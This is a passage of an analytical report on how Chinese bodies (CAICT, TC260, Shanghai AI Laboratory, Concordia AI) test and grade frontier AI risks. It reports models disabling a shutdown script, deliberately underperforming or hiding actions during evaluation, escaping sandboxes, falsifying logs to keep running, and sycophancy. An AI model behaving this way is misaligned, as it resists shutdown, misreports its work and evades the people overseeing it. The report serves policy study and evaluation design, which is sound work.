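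The report's method for setting priorities is more useful. CAICT weighs the severity of a harm, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology behind it. Severe harms that current systems already cause come first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority, because they are likely but less serious. Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence get "medium-low priority", because CAICT considers the potential harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. It still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

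This ranking is a defensible way to allocate a regulator's time, but it is less suitable for testing. Evaluators have to build a test before the danger arrives, so low maturity is partly a reason to start early. The ranking was also soon out of date, because Kimi K3 got around its sandbox only nine months later. That is far from a superintelligence escaping, but it is the kind of behaviour that loss-of-control tests are designed to detect.

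The report does not mention CBRN risks. Concordia AI calls this surprising, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had spoken publicly about their importance. CAICT wrote that Chinese and foreign benchmarks use similar methods but cover different subjects, with foreign ones focusing more on frontier risks and malicious intentions and Chinese ones more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

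### Benchmark 2.0

On 10 February 2026, less than three months after that report, CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. It kept the three original dimensions and added frontier safety, scenario safety (in fields such as energy, finance and transport) and the safety of agents and agent platforms. These six headings divide risks differently from the three classes (inherent, application and secondary risks) in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

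The benchmark covers four items under frontier safety: self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains. Concordia AI's summary gives no test type or scoring rule for any of them, though readers can reasonably guess from the names what each would require.

| Frontier item | Test it would need | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Capability: does the model know what it is and when someone is testing it? | The term can also mean consciousness, which no benchmark can score |
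| Deception | Propensity: does it mislead without an instruction to do so? | A model that recognises the test may behave well only there |
| Loss of control | Capability and propensity: can it evade its operators, and does it try? | Rare behaviour needs very many runs |
| Misuse in dangerous domains | Capability or safeguard | Refusals say little about an open-weight model's abilities |

The misuse item could be the most important change, since "dangerous domains" would naturally include biology and chemistry, which the November report left out. Whether it fills that gap depends on the kind of test. If CAICT counts only refusals, the result will resemble an ordinary content test with questions about more dangerous subjects.

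The scoring is also poorly suited to rare and serious behaviour. In the rounds so far, CAICT has mostly reported rates, such as the share of harmful outputs or refusals. Rates work well for hallucination, where a model that invents facts 2% of the time is better than one that does so 10% of the time. But if a model tries to evade its operators once in every thousand runs, an evaluator who does 100 runs has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of seeing no attempts and recording a perfect score. Once in a thousand may still be far too often for a system that millions of people use.

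### A testing round in 2026

The 2026 assessments began with an open invitation. Companies register a model or product, CAICT runs the tests in June and July, and afterwards it issues certificates and publishes results. Ding picked out one test from each of the round's five categories:

- security of coding models
- trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models
- safety of AI smartphones
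- automation of security work by agents
- an "AI coding autonomy rate", apparently how much programming an AI system does by itself

Several of these concern products or the use of AI for defence, and none obviously tests the new frontier items. Concordia AI likewise found that the categories announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of Benchmark 2.0, and said it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest systematically.

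Because companies choose which products to register, they will tend to submit those they expect to do well, and a certificate is useful in marketing. Certificates name the company, unlike the quarterly scores, but a list of certified products wouldn't show which companies never registered or which ones failed.

CAICT's results for the first quarter of 2026 covered on-device agents, which operate a phone or computer for the user. The agents seldom produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks, so some would have passed a test of content alone. Developers have spent years training models not to say objectionable things, partly because Chinese law requires it, and that training evidently doesn't fully carry over to agents' actions.

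The newest results, published on 5 November 2026, are about sycophancy. CAICT tested whether models keep to the facts, their own judgment and their principles when a user pressures them not to. According to TMTPost's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026), 26 models gave in 9.4% of the time on average, and the worst did so 25.5% of the time. Fourteen models were above 10%, including six above 15%, and eleven were below 5%. Only one was between 5% and 10%, so the average represents few of the models. This split into two groups suggests that only some developers have dealt with the problem. The published summary doesn't name the models.

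TMTPost presents this as the third-quarter edition of the benchmark and does not connect it with the June and July assessments. It may well be separate, with CAICT running quarterly studies of many models alongside the certificates that companies apply for. Sycophancy has some bearing on frontier risk, because people who supervise an AI system need it to tell them things they don't want to hear, but it is much milder than deception, where a model misleads people for some purpose of its own.

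### A second benchmark under the same ministry

MIIT's other safety benchmark, announced in July 2026, comes from the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre. According to Chen, the centre argued that existing frameworks could not meet complex governance needs and that industry needed a standard testing platform to help with compliance. CAICT had released the largest expansion of its own benchmark only five months earlier.

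The centre plans to combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, which feeds a system large numbers of random or malformed inputs to see what breaks. Its six dimensions overlap with CAICT's work in several places.

| The centre's dimension | Nearest match in CAICT's benchmark |
|---|---|
| Content safety | Content safety |
| Value alignment | Content safety, in part |
| Robustness | Adversarial safety |
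| Trustworthiness | The hallucination round of 2025 |
| Fairness | No dimension of its own |
| Privacy protection | No dimension of its own |

The match for trustworthiness relies on ITBear's *国家工业信息安全中心启动大模型安全测评基准建设* (2026), a technology news report that describes this dimension as whether a model's output is true and credible. CAICT's frontier, scenario and agent dimensions have no counterpart among the centre's six headings.

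The plan covers 31 risks in five categories, but Chen's article doesn't list them and names only hallucination, data leaks and jailbreaks as dangers. The 31 could still include a frontier hazard. For example, a question about making a dangerous chemical would fit under content safety, where the evaluator would probably check that the model refuses to answer. Loss of control and the ability to attack a computer network would be harder to fit into the five categories. On the available evidence, this is a compliance benchmark, and a good score on it is not a frontier risk result.

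The two projects may yet converge. For its sycophancy test, CAICT also drew on a 2026 evaluation framework for AI safety in the industry and information technology sector, which is the ministry's field. A shared framework would make it easier to combine results. Developers that join the centre as partners could help design the tests that their own models later have to pass. ITBear reports that partners will help write the standards, develop the testing tools and try them out on typical cases.

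## How do China's national standards classify and grade AI risks?

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the closest thing China has to an official list of AI risks. The committee has published three versions, one each September since 2024. The framework has grown to cover most of the risks that frontier evaluators test for, including some that CAICT's benchmark did not yet cover in late 2025. It sorts risks by source and grades them by how people use an AI system. This makes it more useful to a regulator supervising a hospital or a bank than to an evaluator deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

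### How the frontier hazards got in

TC260 released version 1.0 of the framework on 9 September 2024. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from a European standards project in China, says the framework aims to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, this version already mentioned two frontier hazards briefly: AI could help malicious people obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons, and in an extreme case it might develop self-awareness beyond human control. Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a declaration because it set goals and left the methods for later.

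Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025 and covered weapons in much more detail. Sheehan and Singer quote its warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. TC260 worried that terrorists could get such knowledge from systems that look up outside documents while answering. It proposed keeping sensitive material out of the training data, as Tencent later did with some cybersecurity material for Hy4. This does little to address TC260's example, because those systems can still look up material that was excluded from their training data.

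Version 2.0 also added open-weight misuse, in what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the subject. TC260 warned that flaws in a base model spread to everything built on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Its countermeasure was to assess more closely how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, and it seems to address only the first risk, since criminals can retrain a base model that has no flaws.

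To address loss of control, the 2025 text called for people to keep the final decision at critical stages, and for circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered its discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes.

TC260 published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the drafters included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the internet regulator's own data and technology support centre. The new text reads as if its drafters had been following the evaluation literature. TC260 now warns that a model may take system privileges without permission, refuse a user's instructions, hide its real abilities or actively deceive the people testing it. A box in the text gives cases from industry reports, without naming the models:

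- A model that a user had told to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working.
- A model that noticed it was under evaluation did worse on purpose, or covered up what it had done, to get a more favourable result.
- A model trying to raise its test score broke out of its isolated environment and intruded into real systems outside.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour threatens the validity of safety tests. This is notable because TC260's future standards will depend on those tests.

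The other major addition is the autonomous cyberattack, in which an agent with a legitimate task oversteps its rules, forms the intention to attack and carries out the attack by itself. TC260 separates this from the more familiar problem of a person using AI to attack a network. It thinks an autonomous attack could, at worst, cause a large-scale incident without warning. The preface also calls for vigilance about self-improving AI and asks whether the technology could advance beyond people's ability to foresee and control it.

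### Three classes of risk

Version 3.0 divides risks into inherent, application and derivative ones. Inherent risks come from defects in the technology, meaning the models, algorithms, data, computing facilities and software that AI runs on. Application risks arise when people misuse or abuse AI as a tool, though TC260 also puts the dangers of agents and robots here. Derivative risks are the effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, and TC260 includes the possibility that AI escapes human control. (The official English text also calls these "secondary" risks.)

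SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that version 1.0 of the framework had two classes of risk, and that a third, derivative risks, was added in 2025 to cover matters such as lost jobs and energy use. Geopolitechs lists three classes from the start, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, agrees with SESEC in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

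| Hazard | Where it entered | Class under 3.0's definitions | TC260's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons misuse | 1.0 briefly, 2.0 at more length | Application | Extremists obtain weapons knowledge through a system that looks up documents (from 2.0) |
| Open-weight misuse | 2.0 | Inherent for the weak safeguard, application for the crime | Users remove, weaken or get around a model's safety mechanisms |
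| Deceiving evaluators | 3.0 | Inherent | A model does worse on purpose during a test |
| Autonomous cyberattack | 3.0 | Application | An agent attacks a system in order to finish a legitimate task |
| Loss of control | 1.0 briefly, 2.0 at more length | Derivative | AI escapes human control |

A single chain of events can run through all three classes. Suppose a model hides an ability during testing, its developer releases it as an agent, the agent breaks into a computer network to finish a task, and nobody can then shut it down. Under 3.0, the deception is an inherent risk, the break-in is an application risk, and the inability to shut the agent down is a derivative risk. An evaluator would treat this as one loss-of-control scenario and look for its early stages. Someone who read only the derivative class would see loss of control listed alongside unemployment and pollution, and might miss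 that the behaviour worth testing for is under "model safety".

The classes are also very broad. The inherent class includes hallucination, poor labelling of training data and, under supply chain security, "individual countries" using export controls to cut off chips and software. Chip supply is a real concern for Chinese developers, but evaluators could not measure it by testing a model.

TC260 is more even-handed about open and closed models. It writes that outsiders struggle to audit a closed model's safeguards because the developer designs them alone, under rules it doesn't disclose. People can strip the safeguards out of an open model, and the developer cannot push a fix to every copy.

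### Grading one system

TC260 grades the seriousness of a risk separately from classifying it, using three factors: the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of use. Version 1.0 included only the idea of grading AI systems. Version 2.0 introduced the grading of risks, with five levels that SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Version 3.0 keeps the three factors and includes an appendix on grading principles, which is three pages long in Chinese.

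TC260 is turning the scheme into a national standard. Ten days after releasing 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft the standard, according to Sheehan and Singer. China Briefing reports that the draft also has five levels. It classifies an AI application by its scenario (such as finance or health care), its task (such as content generation, decision support or autonomous control) and its intelligence, which means both capability and autonomy.

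Take an invented agent that runs the pumps for the water supply of a town of 40,000 people.

1. The scenario is a public service, and a mistake could leave homes and a hospital without water. This points to a high grade.
2. The agent operates the pumps itself and doesn't merely advise an engineer. Its task is therefore autonomous control, and its level of intelligence also points to a high grade.
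3. It serves one town, so the scale of use is small.

The grader now has two high factors and one low one, but SESEC's account doesn't include a rule for combining them. As a hypothetical example, suppose the grader scores each factor from 1 to 5 and then uses either the average or the highest score. If the agent gets 4, 4 and 2, the average is 3.3, which would make the risk "considerable", while the highest score would make it "major". If the water company then sells the agent to 300 other towns and the score for scale rises to 5, the average becomes 4.3, or "major", while the highest score would make the risk "extremely serious". Two careful graders could therefore agree on every fact about the agent and still put it on different levels.

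The same model would get a much lower grade as a homework helper in one school. Grading each application separately makes sense for a regulator, who has to decide how closely to supervise the waterworks and the school. But frontier evaluators want to assess the model itself. Before releasing an open-weight model, a company doesn't know in which scenarios or on what scale people will use it, so it can't assess two of the three factors.

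Scale is an especially poor guide to catastrophic misuse, because someone who downloads a model to help with a biological weapon counts as only one user. If the scenario scores 5, the model's intelligence 4 and the scale 1, the average is again 3.3, the same as for the pumps in a single town. Grading by the highest factor would avoid this, as would a separate limit for dangerous capabilities, like the one the Shanghai AI Laboratory has tried to set with its red lines.

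### What an evaluator would still need

To test a model for any of these hazards, an evaluator needs tasks, a scoring rule, elicitation instructions and a cut-off. None of the five chapters or three appendices in 3.0 is a test suite. The description of models that deceive evaluators, for instance, gives examples of the behaviour but doesn't specify how many trials to run or how much deception is acceptable. Sheehan and Singer found the grading system in 2.0 "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic".

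Chinese researchers have shown how to measure a risk described like this. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, a paper from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, tested how often agents did something malicious when they could not finish a task otherwise. Eight of ten frontier models misbehaved more than 65% of the time, according to a summary in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Some agents that thought they might be shut down falsified logs and hid errors to keep running, which is close to the behaviour in TC260's box. The situations were contrived, so 65% is not a rate to expect in ordinary use, but another laboratory could repeat the test and a standards body could set a cut-off for it.

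Officials are fairly open about the gap. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei says that China urgently needs regular professional testing for polluted training data and back doors in open-source components, and of the strength of safeguards. Wang works at the internet regulator's data and technology support centre, which helped draft 3.0. These tests would mostly check whether someone has tampered with a system or can get past its defences. Wang's list doesn't include a test of what a model could do for an attacker once the safeguards are gone.

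### The standards programme

TC260 usually fills such gaps by writing standards. It released Framework 1.0 in September 2024 and by January 2025 had drafted a list of standards needed to implement it. Sheehan and Singer report that some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were finished and in force by October 2025. That is quick for a standards body, but labelling was a comparatively easy place to start because everyone can see whether a label is there, and it fit the government's long-standing interest in online content.

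WG9, the AI safety working group chaired by Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, now does much of the work. It held its second plenary meeting of 2026 in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May. According to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026), more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended and discussed 16 proposed national standards. A group that large can draw on most of the country's expertise, but it may find it hard to agree on a strict threshold, particularly when companies that would have to meet the threshold take part. TC260's list of contributors to 2.0 included Alibaba and Huawei.

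The plans for agents are the most specific. In spring 2026, TC260 published a 90-page report that maps 11 security threats across agents' perception, planning, memory and action. According to AI Safety in China, the report proposes eight new standards and prioritizes six of them for the next one to two years. The first on the list is a basic security framework, and others cover security testing, connections between agents, cooperation among several agents, and the classification of agent applications. Version 3.0 then included a nine-page appendix on agents, three times as long as the one on grading.

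The standard on security testing is the most likely to give evaluators tests they can run. The report focuses on near-term problems such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to the next. It also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which are relevant to loss of control. A test of whether an agent obeys a stop command would be useful for assessing both near-term problems and loss of control. A test for hidden abilities would be harder to standardise, since a model may recognise it.

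### Grading incidents after the fact

TC260 grades AI security incidents on a separate scale from AI risks. On 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0, it released practice guidelines for responding to these incidents. AI Safety in China describes three types of incident: content security, data security and cyberattacks. Cyberattacks include tampering with a model or overloading a service. The guidelines grade severity by the importance of the affected services or data, the business loss and the harm to society.

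| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Especially major | Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security |
| 2 | Major | Mass leak of sensitive personal data |
| 3 | Significant | None in the newsletter's summary |
| 4 | General | None in the newsletter's summary |

Under the guidelines, companies are to prepare response teams and drills, monitor their systems, contain incidents (if necessary by suspending the service or retraining the model), notify regulators of significant incidents and review them afterwards. These measures would also help in a frontier AI emergency. But the guidelines mention AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly, and don't mention loss of control or other dangerous misuse at all. If a model shares hacking techniques, they classify this under content security, along with illegal speech.

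The severity scale also underrates near misses. When Kimi K3 got around a sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute, the event mattered because of what it revealed about the model. An otherwise identical event that harmed no service, cost no money and hurt nobody would score close to zero on all three factors, and might not count as an incident. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses so that they can learn about dangers before a crash, and the same reasoning applies to AI.

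### Does the framework preview regulation?

Sheehan and Singer compare Framework 2.0 to the voluntary risk framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster. They also see signs that TC260 wrote it mainly for Chinese readers. TC260 released it during China's annual cybersecurity week instead of waiting for the UN General Assembly a week later, and asked the regulators of individual industries to adapt the grading system to their own fields. The text also covers what Chinese ministries will do in more detail than a mainly diplomatic document would.

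Wen makes a related argument that companies have good reason to follow 3.0, even though it is not mandatory, because regulators may use it as a yardstick when supervising them. Some of its wording sounds like law. In a television interview with Wen, reposted as 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer said that 3.0 prohibits certain acts when downloading and using open-source models, and called these red lines. Because the framework is voluntary, these prohibitions are not binding.

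The government doesn't seem to be in a hurry to make the framework binding. Geopolitechs argued in a piece on version 2.0 that the internet regulator had become cautious about new binding law after its rules on generative AI, and was using the yearly framework to keep its influence in the meantime. Later events mostly fit this reading. The revised Cybersecurity Law of October 2025 has an article supporting AI risk monitoring and safety evaluation, but AI Safety in China notes that it puts no new duties on developers. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued against a comprehensive AI law, and one of them gave as a reason that conditions were not ripe.

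Even a finished national standard may have less effect than its text suggests. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the standard on basic safety requirements for generative AI services. In a note to the translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. It singles out the measures on personal information and copyrighted works in training data, which are far easier to specify than a limit on deception.

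A more basic obstacle for frontier risk is that China's rules apply to companies that provide AI services and exempt research and the open-sourcing of models, according to a *Science* article by a group that included the lead drafters of two proposed Chinese AI laws and staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek. The group suggested more caution about frontier models. Unless that exemption changes, the government could make every standard in TC260's programme compulsory for services and still have no say over the release of an open-weight model.

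The framework is therefore more useful for predicting which subjects will get standards than what those standards will forbid. Agents will almost certainly get several. For weapons and loss of control, the main question is who does the testing. CNR reports that Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told state television that the evaluation system combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. If those spot checks ever included a dangerous-capability test on an unreleased model, China would have a compulsory frontier evaluation, regardless of the framework's legal status.

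## How does the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework decide that a risk is unacceptable?

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework starts with unacceptable outcomes and works back to the abilities a model would need to cause them. Evaluators test for those abilities and place the model in a green, yellow or red zone, which determines how its developer should release it. Converting test scores into zones is the difficult step. The framework suits frontier evaluation better than TC260's grading system because a developer can test a model before knowing who will use it.

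The laboratory wrote the framework with Concordia AI and released version 1.0 at the World AI Conference in July 2025. The framework is also called SafeWork-F1 because it is part of a group of safety projects named SafeWork. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference describes it as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models. The laboratory applied the framework to 18 models in a technical report published alongside it, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

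Version 1.5 of the framework, from February 2026, was mainly a new round of tests. The project's website, AI45Lab, lists it as an incremental update with newer models and benchmarks. Version 2.0 followed in July 2026, and in November Concordia AI and Zhipu added a companion for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026). The companion lists the areas with red lines in version 2.0 as cyber offence, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. In 2025 the laboratory had tested deception, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and collusion between AI agents as separate areas. The first three would fit under loss of control, but collusion is not on the newer list.

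### The AI-45° Law

The framework's guiding idea, the "45-degree law", predates it. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, presented the law at the 2024 conference, and Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) set it out that December in *Towards AI-45° Law*. They plot a model's capability on the horizontal axis of a graph and its safety on the vertical axis. Ideally, both improve at the same rate, so development follows the diagonal. They allow some deviation, but argue that safety has fallen far behind, a condition they call "crippled AI". Red lines are in the lower right of the graph, where capability is high and safety is low. Yellow lines give warning before a system gets there.

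This is a statement of priorities more than a law, because the angle depends on the units. If a model's capability score rises from 40 to 60 while its refusal rate rises from 70% to 80%, the slope is 10/20, which is an angle of about 27°. If the evaluator scores refusals out of 200 instead of 100, the slope becomes 20/20, or exactly 45°, although the model is the same. Nobody has a common unit for capability and safety. Equal rates of progress also don't close an existing gap, so a developer who starts 30 points below the diagonal and follows the law perfectly will stay 30 points below it.

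A user can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, which moves it straight down the graph, perhaps into the red area, without making it less capable.

Concordia AI reports that in July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, cited the idea as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety.

### From identifying a risk to treating it

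The framework has had the same six stages since version 1.0:

1. **Identification.** The developer works out what could go wrong.
2. **Thresholds.** It sets red and yellow lines for those dangers.
3. **Analysis.** It tests the model to find out whether it has crossed a yellow line. This continues from before development until after release.
4. **Evaluation.** It uses the results to place the model in a zone.
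5. **Mitigation.** It reduces the risk and evaluates the model again, until the remaining risk is acceptable.
6. **Governance.** Risk committees and review boards make sure that the other five stages happen.

The framework sorts risks into four categories: misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. Misuse includes a criminal using a model to attack a network, while an accident could be a flaw in a base model that spreads to the products built on it. The laboratory counts collusion as a systemic risk, and notes that evaluators can't assess it from a single model's capability. The laboratory's 2025 technical report covers every category except accidents.

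The framework connects a danger with a model through what it calls E-T-C analysis. E is the deployment environment, meaning where and under what supervision the model runs. T is the threat source, which could be a malicious user, human error, or a model with goals of its own. C is the enabling capability, the ability that makes the harm possible when there are no extra safeguards. For example, a model that finds software flaws is less of a worry inside a security company that logs every request than on a criminal's own computer, because E and T differ even though C is the same.

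The framework also recommends established techniques for tracing how a capability could lead to harm, such as event trees, which follow a chain of events and its possible branches. In a simple case, a beginner attempting a harmful project with four steps might have a 90%, 80%, 5% and 70% chance of success at the successive steps. If the steps are independent, the whole project succeeds about 2.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.7). A model that raises the first chance to 100% increases the total only to 2.8%, but one that raises the third to 50% increases it to about 25%. Tse and colleagues call abilities like the one needed for the third step "bottleneck capabilities", and these are the ones most worth testing.

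### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

In its 2025 technical report, the laboratory calls an unacceptable outcome a "red line" and a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to one a "yellow line". The companion document adapts the zones that these lines define for open-weight models.

| Zone | Action in the 2025 report | Action for open weights in the 2026 companion |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Full release of the parameters, with documentation |
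| Yellow | Stronger mitigations and controlled deployment | Staged release, access for vetted users, or access only through the developer's servers |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until the developer has adequately reduced the risk | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate again |

The framework's red zone sets an explicit point at which a developer should stop, which the Chinese industry commitments of 2024 lack. Because a red rating has to come before the unacceptable outcome happens, it has to be a forecast based on tests of things that fall well short of that outcome.

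### One red line, worked through

Yang and colleagues list five red lines, taken from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among leading Chinese and Western scientists. One is "assisting weapon development". Biological weapons are the most useful case to examine, because the laboratory acknowledged that it was unsure what its results meant.

The unacceptable outcome is that someone builds a biological weapon with a model's help. In one plausible scenario, the threat source is a person who wants to do this but has little laboratory experience, and the environment is a model they can use without supervision. This person lacks the skill to work out why an experiment failed, so the enabling capability is troubleshooting. The laboratory tests it by measuring how well models find errors in biological laboratory protocols. It chose this test because the skill could "significantly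 lower technical barriers" for people attempting to develop complex biological weapons.

The zone definitions don't specify a score at which a model moves from green to yellow. In its summary of the results, the laboratory places each experiment on a colour scale without giving a number. A model's zone can depend on where the cut-off is set. Suppose experts find 60% of the errors in a test like this, beginners with a search engine find 30%, and a model finds 55%. The model is green if the yellow zone starts at expert level, but yellow if the zone starts where a model becomes clearly more useful than a search engine. Both rules are reasonable, but the second fits the scenario better because a beginner can benefit from a model that scores below an expert.

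Even a well-chosen cut-off would leave a large gap between what the test measures and what causing harm requires. Besides finding mistakes in a written protocol, a person would need materials, equipment and practical skill, and would have to avoid being noticed. The test could therefore overstate the danger if one of these other requirements is the main obstacle, or understate it if a model helps with parts of the work that the test leaves out.

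The laboratory acknowledged that it couldn't close this gap. In 2025 it wrote that, for biological and chemical risks, it was unable to rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and that it would need detailed threat modelling and in-depth assessment to claim more. This describes the evidence fairly but doesn't fit any of the three zones, so a developer can't tell from it whether to deploy a model routinely or with controls. The cautious choice would be to treat the model as yellow, especially if it is open-weight.

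The laboratory's next report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), didn't resolve the question. It accompanies version 1.5 and updates five of the seven areas from 2025, leaving out collusion and the biological and chemical risks.

Other tests are even less related to the danger they are named after. In 2025, the laboratory tested for "uncontrolled AI research and development" by checking whether models secretly pursued other aims while appearing to share their developers' aims. A model could do well on this test and still be able to improve AI systems without human supervision. In 2026, the laboratory studied how agents in the same risk area go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. This is a sensible subject, but a green rating in this area would mean something different in each year.

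The laboratory also ran separate tests of hazardous biological and chemical knowledge in 2025. Like CAICT's coding test, these are flawed because they don't distinguish what a model knows from whether it refuses to answer.

### Setting the line for open-weight models

This last problem affects 13 of the 18 models the laboratory tested in 2025, which were open-source. Tse and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge such a model by what a well-resourced person could get it to do after further training, rather than by how it behaves on release. They write that ordinary tests, in which an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour. Evaluators therefore need to modify the model and test it again.

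The companion also sets a lower threshold for open-weight models. A capability that is acceptable behind a company's safeguards may be too dangerous in a model that anyone can modify, because there are more environments and more threat sources. One skilled team can remove the safeguards and share the modified model with people who could not have removed them. The argument is convincing, but Tse and colleagues give no figure for how much lower the threshold should be.

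The framework adds a fourth factor to E-T-C, societal resilience, which is how well a society can withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. A model crosses the threshold when E, T and C together exceed what society can absorb, so better cyber defences or compulsory checks on DNA orders could make the same model acceptable. This rule is sensible in principle, since risk does depend on defences, but it makes the threshold harder to apply because people everywhere can download an open-weight model. The developer has to make one release decision for all countries, even though the release might be tolerable in a country with strong cyber defences and intolerable in its neighbour.

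How a model compares with others matters too. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below them. A model that only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere adds little risk. They also warn that small increases add up when each release is judged this way, so they recommend periodic reviews of the overall trend. If each of ten releases is 10% riskier than the one before, which may look acceptable each time, the last is about 2.6 times as risky as the model before the first (1.1¹⁰).

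The companion is less persuasive on loss of control. It keeps the red lines for this danger but otherwise leaves it out because it sees no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. There may be little direct evidence yet, but the companion's central argument is that a developer can't monitor, fix or recall a model once people have downloaded it, and a developer would most want to do those things if a model started to act outside human direction.

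### Who has to follow it

The framework is not binding. Shanghai AI Laboratory is not a regulator, and AI Frontiers describes the document as a state-backed laboratory's own strategy for reducing risk. According to Zhou's publications page at Tsinghua University, "international AI safety institutions" have adopted the technical report (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The page doesn't name these institutions, and an institution can use the laboratory's tests without agreeing to stop at its red lines. The tests are fairly easy to use because AI45Lab offers a toolkit that includes benchmarks from the project.

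No company has publicly committed to the framework's thresholds. Zhipu has come closest, because three of the companion's eight contributors work there, but the companion is general guidance for developers and contains no promise by Zhipu to follow it. It therefore doesn't fulfil Zhipu's promise in Seoul to publish a safety framework with thresholds for its own models.

Tse and colleagues cite the staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, but they don't say which zone the model was in. Their table puts full release in the green zone, where the risk has to be broadly acceptable even if someone maliciously retrains the model. Models in the yellow zone can have a staged release, but its last stage is a full release. To justify that stage under the framework, Zhipu would have to publish tests of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed and explain why the results were low enough.

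## Can one risk index compare Chinese and American models?

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform runs the same tests on models from 15 developers in several countries, scores them the same way, and turns the results into a Risk Index. The index therefore compares Chinese and American models more fairly than the companies' own reports do. But it depends heavily on how much credit it gives a model for refusing harmful requests. For open-weight models, the capability scores behind the index are a better guide to the danger.

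Concordia AI, which also helped write the Shanghai framework, launched the platform in November 2025. The platform was the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks, and it covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control in models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Developers' own assessments follow no common standard and lack outside verification, and occasional tests by outsiders don't show how risks change over time. The platform is meant to fill both gaps with regular reports.

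### How two scores become one

Each model gets a Capability Score and a Safety Score, and the Risk Index combines them. The evaluator first has to choose the tests. These are three of the capability tests for cyber offence, with the best score that any model had reached at the start and end of the first report's one-year comparison:

| Test | What the model does | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Answers multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to cyberattacks | 68.9 | 88.0 |
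| CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit | Exploits flaws in test programs | 55.4 | 91.7 |
| CyBench | Solves "capture the flag" security puzzles | 25.0 | 40.0 |

The evaluator then has to put the tests on one scale, and the choice of scale also affects the result. A hypothetical model with all three starting scores would have a plain average of 49.8, and one with all three final scores would average 73.2, a rise of 47%. But WMDP-Cyber offers four answers to each question, so a model that guesses scores about 25. If the evaluator rescales that test so that guessing counts as zero, the averages become 46.3 and 71.9, a rise of 55%.

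Finally, the evaluator combines capability and safety. The index should rise with capability and fall with safety. A simple formula that does this, though Concordia AI's own may differ from it, is:

Risk = C × (1 − w × S/100)

C is the capability score, S is the safety score, and w is the credit the evaluator gives for safeguards, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Suppose model A is capable and well guarded, while model B is weaker and poorly guarded.

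| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (C) | 80 | 50 |
| Safety (S) | 90 | 40 |
| Risk with full credit for safeguards (w = 1) | 8 | 30 |
| Risk with half credit (w = 0.5) | 44 | 40 |
| Risk with no credit (w = 0) | 80 | 50 |

B looks almost four times as risky as A with full credit, but slightly less risky than A with half credit. The order reverses when w is about 0.58, and the evaluator can't tell from the test results which side of that value to choose. The right choice depends on how well the safeguards would hold up against the people the evaluator is worried about.

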